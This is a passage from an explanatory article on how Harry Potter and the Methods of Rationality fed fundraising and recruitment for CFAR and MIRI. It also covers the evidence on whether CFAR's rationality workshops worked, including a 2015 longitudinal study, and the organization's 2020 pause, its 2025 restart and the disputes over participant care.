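| March 2012 | $1.6 million to launch it, in return for a chapter every two days | – |
| December 2012 | Matching drive for $60,000; separately, $1 million in return for full-time work on the story | Matching drive for $115,000 |
| August 2013 | – | Matching drive for $200,000 |
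| December 2013 | Matching drive for $150,000 | $250,000 in matching funds from the investor Peter Thiel |
| January 2015 | Drive for $120,000 | – |

Under the 2011 offer, Yudkowsky would publish one chapter every six days, rising by steps to one every three days if MIRI completed its drive. The following spring, he said that the last set of chapters had ended at one every three days and that this had exhausted him. MIRI therefore probably reached its target, but this does not show how much of the money came from readers.

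Neither of the offers for CFAR seems to have succeeded. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not expect anyone to produce $1.6 million, and by April 2012 he was posting about once a week. In the more serious offer, of December 2012, MIRI, which paid his salary, had agreed to let him write full-time until he finished the story if readers gave CFAR $1 million. That is a large concession for one charity to make to another, and it suggests that MIRI thought it had a lot to gain from CFAR. But in HPMOR's *Progress Report, May 1st, 2013* (2013) he apologized that a MIRI mathematics workshop had taken up most of April, and in June he was still waiting for MIRI to give him time to write.

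CFAR's ordinary appeals had no such conditions. It had raised $47,840 of its $150,000 goal by the start of January 2014, and $49,342 of its $120,000 goal when Yudkowsky wrote about the next drive a year later. Both figures include gifts from people who had never read the novel.

### How many participants came through the novel

CFAR does not appear to have published how many participants came to it through HPMOR. The nearest figure is from LessWrong's 2013 survey, in which about a quarter of users said they had found the site through the story, but most of these users may never have attended a CFAR workshop.

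The survey does show that one route was common. Someone could read the novel, follow its notes to the Sequences, and then see a workshop advertised on LessWrong. The camps that Yudkowsky promoted on hpmor.com in 2012 also appeared on LessWrong, in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, so even an applicant might have struggled to say which notice led them to apply. Jennifer Kahn wrote in The New York Times in 2016 that people tended to hear about CFAR from co-workers, usually at technology companies, or through LessWrong. She did not list the novel as a route, but those co-workers or LessWrong readers could have started with it.

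Suppose half of the people at an early workshop came from LessWrong and resembled the survey's respondents. About one in eight would then have started with HPMOR, and readers who applied straight from the author's notes would add to that. The one-half is only an assumption, but the notes reached a very large audience when the camps were small, so the novel probably supplied more than a handful of the early participants.

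Individual cases are hard to interpret too. In a January 2015 note, Yudkowsky recommended companies started by "HPMOR readers / effective altruists" and named Matt Fallshaw, a founder of the wallet maker Bellroy, as an early CFAR participant. Fallshaw was also on MIRI's board, and the note does not show which of these connections came first.

### Free copies for talented students

In July 2013 Yudkowsky announced that "certain parties" were giving away paperbacks of the first 17 chapters where exceptionally talented young people might find them, such as Stuyvesant High School in New York, the MIT campus and Facebook's offices. He asked readers to help distribute them and to send testimonials, especially if they were academics or had competed in the mathematical olympiad. The announcement came just before the list of CFAR workshops, but he did not present the books as a way to fill the workshops.

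Others later took up the idea. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, backed a $28,000 project to give copies to olympiad winners. The fund argued broadly that these students were unusually able and that the book had already drawn people like them towards the community concerned with AI risk. Critics objected that anyone could read the text free online and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Free access does little for teenagers who have never heard of the book, but those given a copy may not read it either. Astral Codex Ten's grants programme later paid for copies for students in Bangalore, India.

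There is no sign that either grant led readers to CFAR, and the timing made it unlikely, since the regular workshops stopped a year after the first grant and a year before Astral Codex Ten began. The grants fit better with the purpose Yudkowsky described in 2015, to interest gifted mathematicians in AI alignment.

### Is the novel good teaching?

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous Tumblr writer su3su2u1 gave the book one and a half stars out of five. The reviewer admired some of Yudkowsky's changes to Rowling's world, such as a magical ban on writing down powerful spells, but thought that much of what the book teaches is wrong or unreliable. This matters more for HPMOR than for most fantasy, because readers can't easily tell which of Harry's lectures to trust.

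Chapter 87 supports the complaint. In it, Harry refers to work on "hedonic awareness" as if it were established psychology. Yudkowsky explained in the author's note that this was Andrew Critch's private work, "not yet published science", which Critch had developed for a course at Berkeley and then turned into a CFAR unit. A reader who skipped the note would not have known this. The 2-4-6 scene is a good answer to the broader charge, since Yudkowsky reports the experiment correctly and lets the reader fall into the trap. The book's science is uneven, and a reader should check it before relying on it.

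Another defence is that the story makes people want to learn. Yudkowsky opened one note with a message from the parent of a 12-year-old who used to hate mathematics and was now asking about Bayes's rule. He chose that message himself, and wanting to learn a rule is different from using it. By his own account, the exercises were supposed to get people to use what they learned. A novel can describe the sunk cost fallacy and show Harry avoiding it, but Harry reasons well because Yudkowsky wrote him that way, so his successes are no evidence that a workshop can teach anyone else to do the same.

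Before posting Chapter 81 in March 2012, Yudkowsky let his readers try to work out how Harry would escape from his latest predicament. Together they found almost every element of the solution, which amazed him. He also noticed that, after eighty chapters about how to think, many of them had passed over simple, obvious answers in favour of complicated ones and assumed that he had planted the correct hints to deceive them.

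## Whether the training worked: Yudkowsky's later comments and the evidence

In February 2015, a month before he finished HPMOR, Yudkowsky wrote a preface to *Rationality*, the book version of the Sequences, listing five large mistakes he had made in the essays. The largest was failing to realize that people would find this way of thinking harder to practise than to understand. The second-largest was using big, abstract problems as examples, which were too far from people's own lives to practise on easily. He also thought he had written too much about belief and too little about action.

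In the same passage he wrote that CFAR was "working on repairing this huge mistake of mine in a more systematic fashion". He was describing what CFAR had set out to do, and did not say how well it was going. He does not seem to have published a fuller judgement since, though he may have given one in his many social media posts. He thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably, and were "better than nothing".

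### The 2023 interview

In 2023, the day after Time published his call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems, Yudkowsky spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for about four hours, almost entirely about AI. Towards the end, Patel brought up an old essay in which Yudkowsky had called rationality "systematized winning", and asked whether he would have expected some of the world's most successful people to be rationalists by now.

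Yudkowsky answered that this would be so only if everything had turned out closer to the top tenth of his expectations than it did. He added that the essay was about a way of thinking, and that no rationalist community existed when he wrote it. He said that joining such a community and going to its parties matters only if it improves a person's thinking, "and this is apparently hard".

Patel objected that the slogan is true by definition if rationality means whatever helps people win. If it means the principles in the Sequences, he said, then it is fair to ask whether the most successful people use them. He wondered how often Elon Musk thinks in probabilities.

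Yudkowsky replied that he had been correcting a mistake about what "rational" means. In his example from *Star Trek*, Spock loses a chess game to Kirk and complains that the winning move was irrational. He finds the same mistake in causal decision theory, an account of rational choice that many academics accept. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Under causal decision theory, the second player should accept any offer above zero, since a little money is better than none, so a first player who knows this will offer almost nothing. Yudkowsky thinks a theory is wrong about rationality if its followers predictably lose in this way. The richest person is not necessarily the best reasoner, because wealth has many other causes.

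That is a fair defence of the definition. But Patel's question was close to a test Yudkowsky had set in 2009, when he wrote that rationalists should be at the top of every elite whose selection involves thought. In his remark about the top tenth of his expectations, he conceded that this had not happened.

Asked whether consciously adopting these principles leads to more success, Yudkowsky said he thought it had for him, though only in "scattered bits and pieces of slightly greater sanity". He singled out the principle of never letting one's beliefs move in a direction one can predict. Someone who gives a danger a 20 percent chance, but is certain that next year's news will raise the figure to 60, should already believe 60. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. He described his life as a series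 of such jumps ahead, the main one being his decision to start work on the dangers of AI in 2001. He doubted that studying probability theory harder would have got him much further.

### Skills that nobody knows how to teach

Patel's last question was how a young person might work out what to do about AI. Yudkowsky said he had tried to help people along the way but did not think they had got far enough: "they didn't turn into alignment specialists doing great work". According to LessWrong's account of its own history, one purpose of the essays was to produce such people, so by that measure the essays had failed. He was also unsure whether the programmes then steering people into the field were working. Neither of them mentioned CFAR in this part of the interview. It had stopped its regular workshops three years earlier.

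Yudkowsky thinks the missing skill is telling good work from bad. He had picked up some of it from evolutionary biology, where researchers expected natural selection to produce all sorts of pleasant results until George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* showed otherwise. He concluded that an optimizing process with alien aims will not produce nice things, but telling other people this does not enable them to draw the next conclusion themselves. He said that science has the same problem, and that a quarter of Nobel laureates studied under other laureates because working scientists pass on something to their apprentices that nobody has managed to put in a textbook. He had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when participants learned to be specific from their instructors and not from the exercise.

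Yudkowsky explained HPMOR's popularity by saying that readers spent time near a character who thought in a certain way and "picked up a fragment of it", much as they might have from a person. He did not claim that they had picked up very much, or that very many people had.

He returned to the problem in December 2025, in an essay on how he stays sane while expecting AI to destroy humanity. One of his methods is to decide to stay sane: "My mental landscape contains that option; I take it." He expected this to help most readers even less than his other advice. One reader once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic. Two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her, but he thought the same question would be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95 percent of people in her position.

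Another reader tried the essay's technique for getting out of bed, which is to picture oneself getting up and let the body carry it out. The technique failed, but the reader stopped lying in bed anyway. Such a reader could truthfully say on a survey that the advice had worked, which is a problem for any teacher who relies on pupils' reports.

### Participants before and after a workshop

CFAR relied heavily on such reports. A few days after each workshop, it asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how glad they were to have come. The average was 9.3, the same as at the 2011 minicamp. It later asked the same question of 20 randomly chosen alumni who had attended 3 to 18 months earlier. Eighteen replied, and their average was 9.6.

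LessWrong readers were not convinced. People who have paid $3,900 have a motive to believe the money was well spent, and the question itself encourages them to say they are glad. One reader imagined a control workshop that charged the same price to teach useless but impressive-sounding techniques, though he or she admitted it would be unethical. Another had attended several of CFAR's classes over two years, learned nothing useful and advised people to spend their money elsewhere. The scores do show that most people enjoyed the workshops and still felt that way months later.

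CFAR's most careful attempt at an answer is a study of people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, reports that 196 people filled in a survey about a week before their workshop and that 135 of them filled in another about a year later. Their average age was 27. Keys, a CFAR researcher, measured each change as an effect size:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

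A d of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the original group to a position above 62 percent of it. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
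| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Growth mindset (belief that one can change) | 0.07 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about one's biases, faults and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures in Keys's summary, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so the participants' answers really had changed. One of the more concrete changes was that they found a helpful technique once every 59 days instead of once every 98. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried more of them and a larger share worked.

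The study provides much less evidence about whether people reasoned better. Keys included tests of four reasoning errors and gave each question to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could benefit from having seen it. On three of the tests, this left too few answers to detect the error at all, so Keys could not tell whether it had become less common. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share who got it right was 34 percent before the workshop and 43 percent afterwards. With about 60 people in each half, a gap of that size could easily be luck. A study would need roughly 450 in each half to have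 a good chance of detecting it.

The study also had no control group. Keys explained that a randomized one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. CFAR had run a small trial of this kind in 2012, and Keys says that the later gains in emotional stability and confidence matched its results. But CFAR had still not published the trial when the new study appeared. Keys told LessWrong readers that the trial had been too small to be informative and that leaving it unpublished was a mistake. One reader, who had been in a comparison group for the earlier research, trusted the new results less because the trial had not been published. Another suggested an easier control group, made up of people who had wanted to attend but had a scheduling conflict.

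The study had no control group, so Keys tested other explanations for the improvement as far as the data allowed. People who gained nothing might have ignored the second survey, so the staff followed up with those who had attended the last two workshops until 88 percent had replied. The average improvement in that group was no smaller than in the whole sample. People might also have been improving anyway, but those who answered after a year and a half had gained no more than those who answered after six months.

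That second check is weaker than it looks, because ordinary recovery could produce the same pattern as a lasting benefit from the workshop. If people sign up when their lives are going badly, many will recover within a few months whatever they do, and their scores will then stay level. Two of the larger gains, in satisfaction with work and in feeling less stuck, are the kind such a recovery would produce. Keys's main evidence against this explanation was a poll of CFAR's staff, who thought on average that participants arrived at a slightly better time in their lives than usual.

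The two largest effects are also among the least trustworthy. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, so alumni may have learned which answers sound good, as Keys acknowledged. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, which is a better way to find out whether participants had changed, but it had not finished when the study appeared.

Keys, who comments on LessWrong as Dan, wrote that no definitive measure of rationality exists or is likely to exist soon, and that standard psychological scales serve mainly as a sanity check. As a sanity check, the study is encouraging, since people seemed happier and better organized a year later. It still falls far short of the five-year comparison with untrained people that Yudkowsky asked for in 2009.

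Ben Kuhn's review of a workshop he attended shows the same pattern. Beforehand, he thought the odds were about even that the workshop would only make people feel they were improving. A year later, he did not think he had become much better at reasoning, except that he perhaps had more time, motivation and energy for it. The value of that motivation depends on what people do with it. Another alumnus recalled that a workshop finally got him to study how to make AI more capable, which he now regards as harmful.

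### Why CFAR got no further

The group had dropped some of its early ambitions before the first workshop. One of the organizers recalled that they had once hoped to reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had tried to write a unit on sunk costs that would teach the skill even if someone who knew little about rationality read it aloud to a meetup. By 2012 the plan was mostly to teach smaller groups.

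CFAR had also never worked out what failure at its long-term goals would look like, as a staff member said with regret in a LessWrong discussion. Someone then suggested that failure might mean CFAR doing well financially and satisfying its customers, but stopping because its alumni were not measurably more rational. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had described all of this except the stopping in his essay on schools of psychotherapy.

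Speaking only for herself, Salamon (2022) guessed in *Comment reply* at why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. She thinks part of the reason is that nobody understands the mind well enough to rearrange it safely, and that people who change how they think also change the thinking they would need to notice a mistake.

Her most useful point is that CFAR chose what to teach mainly by whether the staff found a class convincing and whether students liked it and seemed changed by it. It gave much less weight to whether the class helped anyone make progress on a difficult outside problem. Salamon says CFAR mostly lacked the safeguard of Yudkowsky's day-job rule for teachers. Outside tests are slow and may show that a class doesn't work, so an instructor who skips them will produce popular classes faster than one who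 doesn't.

Salamon had hoped that concern about AI would keep the teaching honest. But learning whether a technique has helped with AI safety takes years, while seeing whether it has made someone take the subject seriously takes only days. For example, she gave a class called "internal double crux" a prominent place in several programmes, in large part because people often came out of it persuaded that the danger was real. Participants spent about 90 minutes in conversation with themselves about that question, trying to bring their gut expectations and their abstract beliefs into agreement. She based the class partly on the way mathematicians read a proof, going back and forth until they can see why the theorem must be true.

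Salamon now suspects that her technique often helped people talk themselves into things. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer worried about going back, but he burnt out again about a year after he returned. Bob's case alone proves little, but Salamon says she has several like it, and she had reason to judge her own technique more favorably.

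Recruiting added to the pressure. From 2018 to 2020 CFAR ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to find staff for MIRI. Much of MIRI's research was secret, so Salamon wanted visitors to judge its thinking by the people they met. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet when she disagreed with MIRI, and chose classes partly to impress. There were also better influences, such as practical results: Focusing gained standing at CFAR because it had helped people make concrete progress in research.

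A commenter who knew the European workshops replied that CFAR had got quite far, and worried that readers would remember the post as "how CFAR failed". He praised the teaching in some classes and thought the workshops were reasonably balanced, which is hard to achieve because people's errors can cancel out. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a project will take, which makes them too willing to start, but they also give too little weight to distant rewards, which makes them too reluctant. A course that corrected only the first error could leave them worse off. He also blamed the setting, since the San Francisco Bay Area rewards persuasion and feedback in AI safety is slow.

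Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good. She listed several benefits. People at workshops often became more reflective and more ready to make choices, for about four days and to a lesser extent for some months. Many met people they were glad to know, and several techniques, including goal factoring and double crux, seemed to help people think. In 2025 she said that the curriculum was fairly good but "didn't feedback its way to superpowers". Her list and the survey agree fairly well, and neither describes graduates anything like the formidable ones in Yudkowsky's essays.

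### The 2020 stop and the 2025 restart

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon counts about 1,900 guests, including repeat visits, at programmes of four and a half days or longer. A few guests later worked at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, another organization concerned with AI risk.

Salamon says most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Many participants were effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and they minded the $3,900 fee less because they saw it as part of that effort. She says she was frightened about AI all the time and focused most on guests who might do safety research, give money or spread the community's ideas. Donors worried about AI could be satisfied with CFAR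 even if nobody's reasoning improved.

In 2020 she changed her mind about what sort of organization could make things better. Many of the staff had been working more than 60 hours a week for distant benefits that none of them could check. She now wants staff, guests and donors each to have their own reasons to think that CFAR does them or others some good, and says she will close it if that proves impossible. During its break from workshops, CFAR still ran four free ones in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022.

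The restarted CFAR no longer presents itself as a way to help with AI risk, which makes it harder to fund. The November 2025 workshop lost about $28,400, and at the end of that year CFAR had $129,000, enough for about four months. Salamon expected four workshops in 2026 to lose a total of around $130,000. She also says that randomized trials have not verified most of what CFAR teaches.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, publicly objected to the restart. He said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending, because he did not trust some of the staff to look after people in a vulnerable state. In his experience, some colleagues had their own agendas, often unstated, and participants' interests could come second, third or lower. He thought the earlier workshops had the same problem, although for more than 95 percent of participants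 it had not been an issue. He declined to give details, and a reader complained that this left an accusation nobody could answer.

Salamon denied it. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them. The mistakes she admits to concern how CFAR shaped the opinions of the group around it. Someone who had worked on the AI risk workshops added that CFAR had openly described them as recruitment for MIRI. He had been uncomfortable that staff might spend days in personal conversation with a guest and then decide quite quickly in a meeting that the person was not good enough. But he knew of nobody CFAR had exploited.

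The satisfaction scores cannot settle this dispute, because an average of 9.3 does not rule out serious harm to a few people. The only figures on such harm come from Salamon. She knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes among about 1,800 attendees, during or soon after a workshop, and a third in someone CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first.
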